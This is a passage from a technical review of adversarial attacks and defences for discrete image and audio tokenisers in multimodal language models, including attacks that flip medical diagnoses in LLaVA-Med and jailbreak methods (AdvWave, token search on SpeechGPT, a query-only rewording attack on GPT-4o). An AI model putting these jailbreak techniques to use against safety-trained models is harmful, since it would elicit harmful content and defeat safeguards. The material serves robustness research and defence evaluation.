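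In untargeted tests, TiTok's decoded images were the most distorted and FlexTok's the least. The subjects of FlexTok's images remained recognisable even at 8/255. FlexTok's tokens may have kept more of the original content. But FlexTok also has a different kind of decoder, a generative model that builds the image gradually from noise, which may produce a plausible image from damaged tokens. FlexTok's classifier was still highly vulnerable.

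### Measuring the distance before or after quantisation

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared four versions of the feature attack, which differ in whether they use the vector h from before the quantiser or the codebook vector q from after it. These are the accuracies on Imagenette at 4/255 for the small and the larger FuseLIP model, where a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Distance that the attack maximises | FuseLIP-S | FuseLIP-B |
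|---|---|---|
| from h(x) to h(x + δ) | 37.8% | 37.6% |
| from q(x) to h(x + δ) | 39.7% | 42.1% |
| from h(x) to q(x + δ) | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| from q(x) to q(x + δ) | 50.2% | 49.0% |

(The paper's verbal descriptions of the two mixed versions don't match its formulas. The table follows the formulas, which fit the results better.)

The most important factor was whether the attack measured the altered image before or after quantisation. The image's vectors change smoothly before quantisation, so the loss can reflect even slight progress, whereas after quantisation it changes only when a token changes. APGD uses the loss to decide which image to keep, so a loss that moves in jumps gives it less information.

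The fourth version, which attacks quantised vectors, has some of the missing-gradient problem that the first version avoids. The derivative of a squared distance is proportional to the difference between the two vectors. In the fourth version, that difference is exactly zero at every position where the token hasn't changed, so those positions contribute no gradient. Bhagwatkar and colleagues are therefore only partly right to treat the gradient as the same in all four versions because the straight-through estimator ignores the quantiser.

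### Narrow cells

The researchers then counted how many of TiTok's 128 tokens the feature attack changed, separating the attacks that made FuseLIP give a wrong answer from those that failed:

| | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP-S, ε = 2/255 | 124.5 | 76.8 |
| FuseLIP-S, ε = 4/255 | 127.4 | 125.4 |
| FuseLIP-B, ε = 2/255 | 122.8 | 118.3 |
| FuseLIP-B, ε = 4/255 | 127.0 | 126.0 |

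At 4/255, about 98% of the tokens changed even when the attack failed. The quantiser's cells must therefore be narrow compared with how far the encoder's output can move within this budget. In terms of the toy model with one input and two tokens, the attacker's budget exceeded the margin at almost every position. At 2/255, about 40% of the tokens stayed the same in failed attacks on FuseLIP-S, but fewer than 8% did in failed attacks on FuseLIP-B.

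So margins don't explain why the attack failed at 4/255. The new tokens presumably had much the same effect on FuseLIP as the old ones. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects and found that harm depended on how far the vectors moved, not on how many tokens flipped. In its tests on a medical tokeniser with UniTok's architecture, random noise flipped 28% of tokens at 2/255 and 75% at 8/255 but barely affected the answers.

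Work on watermarking provides independent evidence. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) wanted to mark AI-generated pictures, which involved recovering the tokens from which a model had generated them. They decoded 1,000 generated token sequences into pictures and tokenised the pictures again. Only 66% of the tokens came back unchanged, compared with 99.5% in a similar test with text. This should have been an easy case, because each picture was decoded from exact codebook vectors, which lie inside their cells and not on the boundaries. The share of unchanged tokens fell to 31% after heavy JPEG compression and to 17% after added noise. Jovanović and colleagues partly blame the tokeniser's training, which had never included decoded images.

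Wider cells would keep more tokens unchanged under attack, but they would also lose more detail from the input. In speech, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) found in *Trade-offs between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs* that coarse quantisation suppressed the attacker's changes but damaged the words, while fine quantisation preserved both.

### Adversarial training of the encoder

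Instead of widening the cells, a developer can reduce how far the encoder's output moves. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' adversarial training does this by changing only the encoder, while the codebook stays frozen. The objective is

minimise over θ: the average over images x of [ max over δ of Σ_i ‖h_i^θ(x + δ) − h_i^orig(x)‖² ]

where θ stands for the encoder's weights, h^θ is the encoder in training and h^orig is the original one. For each image, the inner step runs the feature attack for 10 steps, and the outer step adjusts the encoder so that the attacked image produces nearly the same vectors as the clean image did originally. The largest change allowed in the inner step is the training radius. Keeping the original vectors as the target means that every token keeps its meaning, so the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model. Training took one pass through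 ImageNet and used no labels.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for the continuous encoder that LLaVA uses. A continuous encoder passes any remaining error on to the language model, whereas a quantiser can remove the error completely if it is smaller than the margin. In the toy model, where h was 0.40 and the margin 0.10, an encoder whose output stayed within 0.09 of 0.40 would always produce the same token. The training therefore doesn't have to reduce the distance to zero, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out.

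Under the end-to-end attack, UniTok-MLLM's average accuracy on question answering was:

| Training radius | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| 12/255 | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

A radius of 8/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7.8 points and raised accuracy at the larger attack budget by 33 points. Larger radii lowered accuracy on unaltered images further, with almost no gain under attack. With the 8/255 radius, UniTok's average classification accuracy was 77.8% without an attack and 50.1% at 4/255, but accuracy varied widely between datasets. Under attack, it was 82.7% on Imagenette but only 23.6% on the full ImageNet test, which has a thousand classes. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 67.3% to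 58.3%.

Training only the encoder also saves compute. For the small FuseLIP model, one training step took 1.17 seconds per image and updated 25.8 million parameters, compared with 2.56 seconds and 68 million parameters for adversarial training of the whole model. The saving should be much larger for UniTok-MLLM, whose language model has seven billion parameters.

Adversarial training of a whole classifier gave better results on the task it was trained for: 79.4% on Imagenette at 2/255, against 64.4% for encoder-only training. But when the researchers put the resulting tokeniser back into FuseLIP, accuracy on two retrieval tasks without any attack was only 31.8% and 15.2%, compared with around 60% for encoder-only training. They attribute this to overfitting. Another likely cause is that this training also changed the codebook, so the tokens no longer meant what FuseLIP had learned. (Some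 entries in this comparison match results that the paper gives elsewhere for a different model size, so small differences in it are unreliable.)

### How robust the trained encoders are

The trained encoders appear to resist the feature attack almost completely. UniTok-MLLM with a training radius of 8/255 scored 59.1% on question answering under a 4/255 attack, the same as without an attack. In most of the settings tested on FuseLIP, the attack changed an average of 0.0 out of 128 tokens.

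The end-to-end results show that these figures are too good. FuseLIP with the same training radius fell from 89.6% to 69.0% on Imagenette at 2/255. FuseLIP receives only tokens from the image, so at least one token must have changed in every picture whose label changed. The feature attack therefore missed token-changing images that were within the budget. This is unsurprising, since the encoder was trained against that attack, but it means that the counts of zero are little evidence of the true margins. The weaker feature attack can greatly overstate robustness. On ImageNet at 4/255, UniTok with a training radius of 4/255 kept 62.5% under the feature attack and 10.5% under the end-to-end attack.

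Loughzali and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this in medical imaging. They adapted the defence to keep vectors from crossing cell boundaries, and trained it on just 128 images. It held up well against the attack used in training. But under BPDA, which attacked the defended system directly, the score for distinguishing sick from healthy patients fell to about zero on the three tokenisers with learned codebooks. Guessing would score 0.5. The small training set may explain much of the collapse, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues' encoders did keep some robustness under end-to-end attack. Their figures are still upper limits on robustness, because attacks they didn't report might lower them. For example, Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not report a test with the blended codebook vectors that had succeeded against audio codecs where BPDA stalled.

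The protection also depends on the attacker making only small changes to the image. With a training radius of 8/255, even the feature attack reduced UniTok-MLLM to 37.1% when the perturbation limit was raised to 16/255. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, in which a malicious user could alter the image without limit.

### Whether the quantiser contributed

If quantisation helps adversarial training, a token-based model should gain more from it than a model with continuous features. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, one of the question sets that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used. Both groups report results for a training radius of 4/255:

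| Model | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original encoder | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, trained encoder | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |
| UniTok-MLLM, original encoder | 73.2% | 14.4% | 8.5% |
| UniTok-MLLM, trained encoder | 67.4% | 50.5% | 44.4% |

The token-based model did better under attack, and its lead was 14 points at the larger budget when both models had robust encoders. This fits the idea that a quantiser removes small errors, but the models also differ in their encoders and language models, and they faced different attacks. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that an undefended LLaVA, tested on the same question set at 8/255, kept 26.3% under a single APGD attack and 0% under a stronger combination of attacks. A 14-point difference between two separately run tests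 could therefore easily come from the attacks alone. A proper test would use one trained encoder and measure the model with and without the quantiser, using the strongest attack for each.

There may also be a limit to how robust this defence can make a model. Malik and colleagues argue that forcing a robust encoder to match the original one restricts how robust it can become. They replaced LLaVA's encoder with one trained on attacked images throughout its large-scale training on pictures and captions, then trained the rest of LLaVA to work with it. Average accuracy on question answering under the stronger attack at 8/255 was 25.9%, compared with 14.2% for an encoder trained by Schlarmann and colleagues' method. The tokeniser defence has the same constraint, and it is stricter in practice because the codebook is frozen too. Removing the constraint would mean training a new codebook and training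 the language model to use a new set of image tokens, which would lose the low compute requirements that make encoder-only training attractive.

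## Medical image tokenisers: which token changes do harm

Some attacks on FuseLIP changed about 98% of TiTok's tokens but left the answer correct, so changing tokens does not always do harm. In November 2026, Loughzali and colleagues tested what makes a token change harmful by attacking four tokenisers on medical images with two methods that usually changed nearly every token. On MedITok, a tokeniser made for medical images, one method ruined the diagnosis while the other did little damage.

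### Two uses of the same tokens

The four tokenisers cover the main kinds of quantiser. LlamaGen VQ-16 picks each token from a single learned codebook, FSQ uses finite scalar quantisation, and UniTok uses eight codebooks at each position. MedITok shares UniTok's architecture. Ma, Ji and colleagues (2025) started its encoder from UniTok's weights and trained it further on about 33 million medical images (*Unified Medical Image Tokenizer for Autoregressive Synthesis and Understanding*).

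Loughzali and colleagues used chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), photographs of the retina (with or without diabetic eye disease that needs referral) and close-up images of skin lesions (malignant or benign). They attacked 256 images of each type, half from each class.

A medical system can decode an image's tokens back into a picture for an ordinary image classifier, or it can classify the tokens directly. For direct classification, the researchers trained a linear probe, a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the quantised features.

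They measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (2024) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two ill people score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy people score 0.6 and 0.1. The ill person scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *%diag_test* (2025) describes a test with an AUC of 0 as one that calls every healthy person ill and every ill person healthy. An attack that only erased the diagnostic information would therefore leave an AUC of about 0.5, while an AUC far below that means the attack has reversed the scores.

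Loughzali and colleagues measured ε on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so their budgets need halving before they can be compared with those measured on the usual scale. Their 2/255 is one brightness level, equivalent to 1/255 in the tests on TiTok and UniTok. However, two captions in the paper's appendix describe the same budgets as following "the pixel convention", so the conversion is uncertain. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file would also have to round every change to a whole brightness level, which could weaken an attack this small.

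### Crossing a boundary and going beyond it

When the researchers attacked the image classifiers without a tokeniser, AUC fell to 0.00 at every budget. They then ran three attacks through the tokenisers, each with 50 steps of projected gradient descent.

The label-guided attack uses the correct diagnosis to raise the loss of the classifier that reads decoded images. It passes the gradient back through the classifier, decoder, quantiser and encoder.

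The boundary attack uses no labels and needs only the tokeniser's weights, which are public. It pushes each encoder output towards the nearest boundary of its cell and keeps pushing after the output has crossed. It builds on the feature attack of Bhagwatkar and colleagues and, like that attack, measures its progress on the encoder outputs before they are quantised.

The control attack is identical to the boundary attack until a token flips, after which moving the encoder output further does not improve its objective. Let m be the margin of an encoder output h, counted as negative once h has left its original cell. The boundary attack essentially makes m as low as the budget allows, while the control attack lowers max(m, 0), which stops falling at the boundary.

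Suppose the codebook is {0, 1, 2, 3} and h starts at 0.40, which the quantiser turns into 0. The control attack moves h just past 0.5 and stops, so the quantiser outputs 1. The boundary attack might move h to 2.8, which becomes 3. Both attacks change one token, but the boundary attack's new value is three times as far from the original 0.

At ε = 2/255, the AUCs, averaged over the three types of image, were:

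| Tokeniser and use | No attack | Label-guided attack | Control attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16, decoded | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.940 | 0.901 |
| VQ-16, direct | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| MedITok, decoded | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.923 |
| MedITok, direct | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.868 | 0.239 |
| UniTok, decoded | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.939 | 0.921 |
| UniTok, direct | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.886 | 0.721 |
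| FSQ, decoded | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| FSQ, direct | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.764 | 0.769 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 128 images in each class, chance can shift an AUC by a few hundredths, so VQ-16's drop of 0.027 in direct use under the boundary attack may be due to chance. MedITok's drop from 0.919 to 0.239 is far too large to be explained that way.

The label-guided attack drove the decoded AUC to 0.013 or below on all four tokenisers, but the AUC for direct use stayed between 0.744 and 0.780. The boundary attack had the opposite effect on MedITok. Loughzali and colleagues call this "path-dependence" and sensibly conclude that developers should test a tokeniser separately for each use. But the table doesn't show that direct use resists label-guided attacks, because the attack was optimised only against the classifier of decoded images. A label-guided attack on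 the probe itself would probably succeed, since the end-to-end attacks of Bhagwatkar and colleagues cut UniTok's classification accuracy to zero.

On retinal photographs, an attack without labels cut MedITok's direct AUC from 0.987 to 0.038 at a budget of 8/255, so the probe ranked nearly every pair of ill and healthy images the wrong way round. An AUC so far below 0.5 is surprising for an attack that doesn't use labels. A likely reason is that the attack moves each image's features away from where they started, which tends to move ill cases towards the healthy side and healthy cases towards the ill side.

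### Why displacement matters more than the flip

The share of tokens that flipped at 2/255, and the distance that the encoder's output moved, were:

| Tokeniser | Flipped, label-guided | Flipped, control | Flipped, boundary | Distance, control | Distance, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 85.0% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 35.9 | 75.3 |
| MedITok | 81.3% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 21.6 | 50.2 |
| UniTok | 83.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 11.3 | 22.8 |
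| FSQ | 43.7% | 96.5% | 80.6% | 1.7 | 1.8 |

(The distances are comparable only within a row, because each tokeniser has its own scale.)

A change of one brightness level could flip at least 96% of the tokens in each of the four tokenisers. The margins therefore gave practically no protection against an attacker who aimed at the cell boundaries. The control attack flipped 99.3% of MedITok's tokens but left its direct AUC at 0.868. The boundary attack flipped slightly fewer tokens but moved the encoder's output more than twice as far, and the AUC fell to 0.239.

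The distance the encoder's output moves can affect the probe only by changing the tokens, because the probe never receives the output itself. If the output barely crosses a boundary, its new codebook vector is close to the old one, but a larger move can produce a very different vector. The rest of the model uses the vector, not the token's number, so replacing a token with a near neighbour changes little.

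Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction*, had found the same tolerance without any attack. They tokenised images with VQGAN, a widely used tokeniser, and replaced each codebook vector with roughly its twelfth-nearest neighbour. The average squared error of the decoded image rose from 0.076 to 0.104, but the picture still looked nearly identical. More distant replacements did more damage.

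Decoded images in the medical study followed the same pattern. LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, was about 0.04 between the original images and MedITok's reconstructions. At 8/255, LPIPS was 0.163 under the control attack and 0.472 under the boundary attack.

But displacement is only part of the explanation, because the direction of a change matters as well as its size. The label-guided attack flipped fewer tokens than the control attack in the three learned codebooks, yet still reversed the diagnosis from decoded images almost completely. On FSQ it did so while leaving more than half of the tokens unchanged. An attacker who knows which changes the classifier is sensitive to needs fewer of them.

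A large displacement can also be harmless. The boundary attack moved VQ-16's encoder output twice as far as the control attack did, with almost no effect on direct use. A flaw in the attack may partly explain this. VQ-16's quantiser rescales every vector to a standard length before choosing a token, but the researchers computed the margin without this rescaling. Some of the displacement may therefore have been a change in vector length, which the quantiser ignores.

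The FSQ result fits Loughzali and colleagues' explanation well, although they describe it as an exception because the boundary attack did no more damage there than the control. Both attacks moved FSQ's encoder output about equally far, so they should do about equal harm.

MedITok had the best direct AUC without an attack, but the attack lowered it by 0.680, compared with 0.186 for UniTok. Medical training did not make MedITok robust, and may have made it more fragile than UniTok, whose weights it started from. But Ma and colleagues also changed the training method, so the medical images may not be responsible.

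### Changing the answers of LLaVA-Med

LLaVA-Med is a Microsoft model that answers questions about medical images. Ma and colleagues replaced its continuous image encoder with MedITok and retrained the model to use MedITok's output. Loughzali and colleagues ran the boundary attack on MedITok alone and gave the altered images to this version of LLaVA-Med. The attack did not use the question, the correct answer or any gradient from the language model.

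They asked what kind of scan an image was and which part of the body it showed. The table covers the 99 combinations of image and question that the model answered correctly without an attack:

| ε | Boundary attack: distance | Boundary attack: still correct | Control attack: distance | Control attack: still correct | Random noise: still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 50.6 | 59% | 24.9 | 96% | 99% |
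| 4/255 | 65.1 | 13% | 32.2 | 97% | 99% |
| 8/255 | 71.3 | 1% | 38.6 | 98% | 98% |

Displacement can explain why accuracy fell from 59% to 1%, but the number of flips can't, because both attacks flipped at least 98.7% of tokens at every budget. The control attack's largest displacement, 38.6 at a budget of 8/255, was smaller than the boundary attack's at 2/255, and it did far less harm. This is the study's best evidence that displacement matters, because the relationship holds across budgets as well as between attacks.

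The random-noise result counts against Loughzali and colleagues' warning that ordinary compression or transmission errors could cause the same failures without an attacker. Such errors are not perfectly random, but they are unlikely to shift thousands of features in a coordinated direction.

The attack also changed diagnoses. LLaVA-Med correctly described seven healthy retinas before the attack, but reported disease in all seven at 8/255. It missed the disease in three of ten diseased retinas that it had diagnosed correctly. With skin lesions, it called all six malignant ones benign, but only two of ten benign ones malignant. The attacked skin images seem to have no longer carried much useful information, so the model defaulted to "benign". At 8/255 the model also described a chest X-ray and a retina as pictures of the abdomen showing the liver. An attacker using this method can make the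 model wrong but does not choose the wrong answer, unlike in the targeted attacks on UniTok-MLLM, where the attacker chose what the model wrote.

These results come from one generative model and 20 images of each type. The model output "no" to the question about pneumonia for all 20 chest X-rays, ten of which showed pneumonia, so the researchers left that question out of their main results. Microsoft's model card for *LLaVA-Med-v1.5-Mistral-7B* restricts it to research and rules out clinical use, although the researchers call LLaVA-Med a deployed model. A clinical product that uses a public tokeniser could have the weakness this attack exploits, but the results don't show that any hospital system does.

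### Six defences and an adaptive attack

Loughzali and colleagues tried two defences that add noise, one to the pixels and the other at the quantiser. They also fine-tuned the encoder so that attacked images kept their original tokens, and fine-tuned the decoder so that it produced a realistic image even from attacked tokens. The remaining two defences combined encoder fine-tuning with one of the others. The AUCs under the boundary attack at 8/255 were:

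| Defence | MedITok, decoded | MedITok, direct | UniTok, decoded | UniTok, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.697 | 0.104 | 0.856 | 0.409 |
| Noise on the pixels | 0.889 | 0.828 | 0.902 | 0.835 |
| Noise at the quantiser | 0.719 | 0.105 | 0.843 | 0.410 |
| Encoder fine-tuning | 0.720 | 0.125 | 0.847 | 0.653 |
| Decoder fine-tuning | 0.869 | 0.104 | 0.890 | 0.409 |
| Encoder and decoder fine-tuning | 0.870 | 0.125 | 0.900 | 0.653 |

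The sixth defence, which combined encoder fine-tuning with noise at the quantiser, changed direct AUC by less than 0.013 compared with encoder fine-tuning alone. Decoder fine-tuning can't help direct use, because the probe doesn't use the decoder.

Adding noise to the pixels looks like the best defence here, though it barely helped VQ-16 or FSQ. It probably works by disrupting the attacker's coordinated pattern before the encoder amplifies it. But an attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many random draws, as attacks on randomised image classifiers do. The paper gives BPDA results for the fine-tuning defences but not for this one, so the 0.828 may not hold under a proper adaptive attack.

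The fine-tuning defences failed when the attack targeted the defended system itself. In static tests, which reuse attack images made on the undefended tokeniser, their decoded AUCs ranged from 0.858 to 0.996. (These must come from milder conditions than the table, where some averages are lower.) Under BPDA, which attacked the defended system through its quantiser, the AUCs fell to about zero on every tokeniser except FSQ. With FSQ, they ranged from 0.014 to 0.781 on retinal and skin images. That range is too wide to support a general claim of robustness, and a longer or better attack might lower the AUCs further.

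Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the static gains came from gradient obfuscation, also known as gradient masking. This explains only part of the result, because BPDA also changed the attacker's objective. The static tests in the table use the boundary attack, which has no labels, while BPDA optimised directly against the diagnosis. The defences seem to have failed mainly because they were prepared for a different objective from the one used to attack them. Encoder fine-tuning, which adds no new step that blocks gradients, kept an average AUC of 0.800 to 0.915 against the kind of boundary objective used in its training. But it fell to about zero on the three learned-codebook tokenisers under a Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each value.

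### What the smoothing defence certifies

Adding noise at the quantiser is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. The system adds random noise to the encoder's output, quantises it, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this guarantee for any classifier that receives a noisy input.

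Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability that the classifier gives its most common answer under that noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The most common answer stays the same for every change to the input that is shorter in total than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5. With two possible diagnoses, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

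Cohen and colleagues added the noise to the pixels, so their guarantee covers changes to the image up to a given radius. When the noise is added after the encoder, the same theorem covers only changes to the encoder's output. A defender who wanted a guarantee about pixels would also have to prove a limit on how much the encoder amplifies small changes, and that amplification is what made the quantiser's own margins so weak.

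The certificate also covers only very small movements. Loughzali and colleagues used 100 noisy samples per certificate, with a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 100 agree, a defender can conclude only that p_A is at least about 0.93, which limits the certified radius R to about 1.5σ. At the largest fixed noise level they list, 0.1, R is at most about 0.15. At 2/255, the boundary attack moved MedITok's encoder output by 50.2. If the noise and the distance are in the same units, as they appear to be, that movement is more than 300 times this radius.

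This explains how a certified defence could score 0.000 against the label-guided attack on every tokeniser. The attack doesn't contradict the theorem, because it moves the encoder's output well outside the certified radius. Small amounts of noise can change the token only when the output lies close to a boundary, so they can't restore the original token after this attack. The paper credits the defence with keeping 73% to 94% of the original AUC against the boundary and control attacks, but the undefended tokenisers kept almost the same share of their decoded AUC under the boundary attack (74% to 93%).

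A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. With FSQ, the system certified at least 98% of the chest X-rays and retinal photographs, but its accuracy was exactly 0.500. Half of the images came from each class, so a classifier that always gave the same diagnosis would also score 0.500, and it could be certified on every image because noise would never change its answer. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the answer is both correct and certified. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and an ordinary accuracy of 67%.

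## Speech models that read audio as tokens

A quantiser blocks a gradient attack only if the attacker has to send a gradient through it. In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2024) avoided this by searching first for tokens that make a speech model comply with a harmful request, and then for a recording that produces those tokens. The attack succeeded on 60% of harmful requests to SpeechGPT, a model that reads speech as tokens. Later attackers found tokens that worked against SpeechGPT without using gradients, and disrupted other speech systems by attacking only the encoder.

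### How SpeechGPT turns speech into tokens

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SpeechGPT*, added speech tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's language model LLaMA. An encoder called HuBERT turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, one for each frame of about a fiftieth of a second. The tokeniser also holds a list of cluster centres from k-means, a standard method for sorting vectors into groups. It assigns each frame to the nearest centre:

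token(x) = argmin over i of ‖x − c_i‖²

Here x is the frame's vector and c_i is the i-th centre. If neighbouring frames get the same token, SpeechGPT keeps only one copy. With about 1,000 centres, a second of speech becomes at most about 500 bits, roughly 500 times fewer than in an ordinary recording with 16,000 samples per second.

SpeechGPT's tokeniser performs vector quantisation with the cluster centres as the codebook, so the true gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the waveform is zero. The straight-through estimator can't be applied directly, because the language model has its own vector for each token that started as random numbers and has no fixed relation to the cluster centre. Rando and colleagues had to train a shortcut network to get around the same mismatch in Chameleon.

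### Splitting the attack in two

Kang and colleagues first ignore the waveform and search for a sequence of audio tokens that makes the language model begin the reply the attacker wants. GCG solves the same kind of problem for text, and no quantiser lies between the tokens and the loss.

The second search doesn't use the language model. It keeps the chosen tokens fixed and adjusts the waveform by gradient descent until the encoder's vector for each frame is closest to the centre of that frame's target token. The gradient is exact because no quantiser lies between the waveform and the encoder's output. Neither search uses the quantiser's derivative, which was the zero in the chain rule.

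The second search needs a measure of how close the recording is to producing the target tokens. Kang and colleagues call theirs the retention loss. For a frame with vector x and target token t, it is

max( ‖x − c_t‖² − min over i ≠ t of ‖x − c_i‖² + α, 0 )

and the attack adds this up over all frames. The loss reaches zero only when the target centre is closer than every rival, with α to spare.

Suppose the centres are 0, 1 and 2, the target is 1, α is 0.5 and x starts at 0.40. The squared distance is 0.36 to the target and 0.16 to the nearest rival, so the loss is 0.70. Raising x lowers the loss at a steady rate of 2, even though the token doesn't change until x passes 0.5. The search stops at 0.75, where the loss is zero. (The formula printed in the paper uses the farthest rival instead of the nearest. In this example the loss would then be zero from the start, with the wrong token. The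 text describes the version given here.)

The attacker's search stops 0.25 beyond the boundary, which gives the new token a margin. This margin protects the attack because slight distortion of the finished recording won't change the tokens.

Splitting the problem into two searches has drawbacks. The first search may return tokens that no recording can produce, and the second treats every wrong token as equally bad, although some affect the reply more than others. Kang and colleagues made the second search easier by adding a short stretch of noise after the spoken request, shaped to resemble a car horn. This leaves the original words intact, and the added sound has no fixed limit on its size.

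### Success on three models

Kang and colleagues used 520 spoken requests for harmful or illegal help, and a language model judged the replies. They compared AdvWave with plain requests and with three text jailbreaks read aloud by a speech synthesiser. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AudioJailbreak*, class SpeechGPT as a discrete model and the other two as continuous. The success rates were:

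| Model | Audio input | Plain request | Best text jailbreak, read aloud | AdvWave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | Discrete tokens | 5.3% | 17.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous features | 1.5% | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| Llama-Omni | Continuous features | 52.3% | 54.6% | 75.1% |

Only SpeechGPT needs the two-part search. In models without a quantiser, the attacker can optimise the waveform directly for the target reply. AdvWave's average success of 74.6% therefore comes mostly from models with no quantiser to block the gradient.

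The attack succeeded least often against SpeechGPT, but Llama-Omni complied with more than half of the plain requests even without it. If every request that worked without the attack also worked with it, AdvWave succeeded on about 48% of the remaining requests for Llama-Omni, 58% for SpeechGPT and 88% for Qwen2-Audio. By this measure, SpeechGPT, the discrete model, was easier to attack than one continuous model, Llama-Omni, but much harder than the other, Qwen2-Audio. Kang and colleagues think SpeechGPT's resistance probably comes from its extensive training on user conversations rather than from its tokens.

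### A query-only attack on GPT-4o

Kang and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o's speech interface, without using its weights or gradients. A language model reworded the request, for example as role play, and a speech synthesiser read it out. A judge model scored GPT-4o's reply, and the language model used the score to revise the wording. This took fewer than 30 queries per request. Across 11 categories of harmful request, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 8.2% for plain requests. Recordings optimised on SpeechGPT and transferred to GPT-4o did poorly.

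In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) independently tested the query-only method in a benchmark of 12 models. It was the strongest of eight attacks, with a success rate of 96.2%. They used it for their main results because it outperformed AdvWave's gradient version.

Gradient masking may be the reason when a black-box attack beats a white-box one, but the two versions of AdvWave also work differently. The query-only version rewrites the request, while the gradient version keeps the wording and adds noise. A tokeniser is unlikely to stop the rewritten request, because it has to preserve the words for the model to be useful.

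### Searching SpeechGPT's tokens without gradients

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, also searched for tokens first and then for a recording, but their token search used no gradients. They added random tokens to the end of a spoken request, tried several replacements at each position and kept the one that gave the lowest loss. They call this a white-box attack, but the attacker doesn't need the language model's weights, only the tokeniser, the prompt format, the component that turns tokens back into sound, and the loss values.

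After finding a sequence of tokens, Ma and colleagues converted it into sound. Tokenising the new recording doesn't always give back the same tokens, as Jovanović and colleagues found with images. Ma and colleagues therefore added noise to the recording and adjusted it until the recording's tokens matched the original sequence.

They tested 60 questions, ten from each of six forbidden categories:

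| Audio sent to SpeechGPT | Average success |
|---|---|
| Plain spoken question | 23% |
| Fictional scenario written by hand and read aloud (Voice Jailbreak) | 75% |
| Searched tokens alone, with no spoken question | 83% |
| Spoken question followed by searched tokens | 89% |

The difference between 83% and 89% is about four questions, so it could be chance. The higher rate is also weak evidence that this attack is better than AdvWave, which reached 60.3%. Plain questions succeeded 23% of the time here but only 5.3% of the time in Kang and colleagues' tests, so the questions were probably easier or the judging more lenient.

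Ma and colleagues don't report how often the token sequences worked before they were turned into audio. Since that rate can't have been above 100%, the conversion lowered the success rate by at most 11 percentage points on average. They attribute failures mainly to the number of added tokens and to long, specific target replies, which suggests that the actual drop was smaller. By comparison, the success rate of Chameleon's one-hot images fell by 24 points when they went through the real tokeniser.

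Rebuilding required enough noise. The mismatch between the intended and actual tokens fell sharply only after the noise limit passed 0.04, and the success rate rose with the limit, to more than 93% at 0.1. Below 0.04, some frames probably couldn't move far enough to reach the right cluster. This is a real barrier, like the one in the toy model with a budget of 0.04, but it disappears when the attacker can add more noise.

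### Moving the encoder's output before quantisation

An attacker who only wants a system to mishear doesn't have to choose any tokens. Zhang and colleagues attacked the encoder's continuous output, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did with images. They looked for a small change δ to the recording x that solves

minimise over δ: Σ_k cos( f_k(x), f_k(x + δ) )

Here f_k is one of several encoders, and cos is the cosine similarity between its outputs for the original and altered recordings. The attack pushes the outputs of all the encoders away from their original directions at once. Zhang and colleagues used S3Tokenizer (which produces discrete tokens), HuBERT, the encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper, and a standard set of hand-designed sound features. An extra term hides the noise under louder parts of the speech.

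This attack works in the same way on discrete and continuous systems, because it never uses the quantiser.

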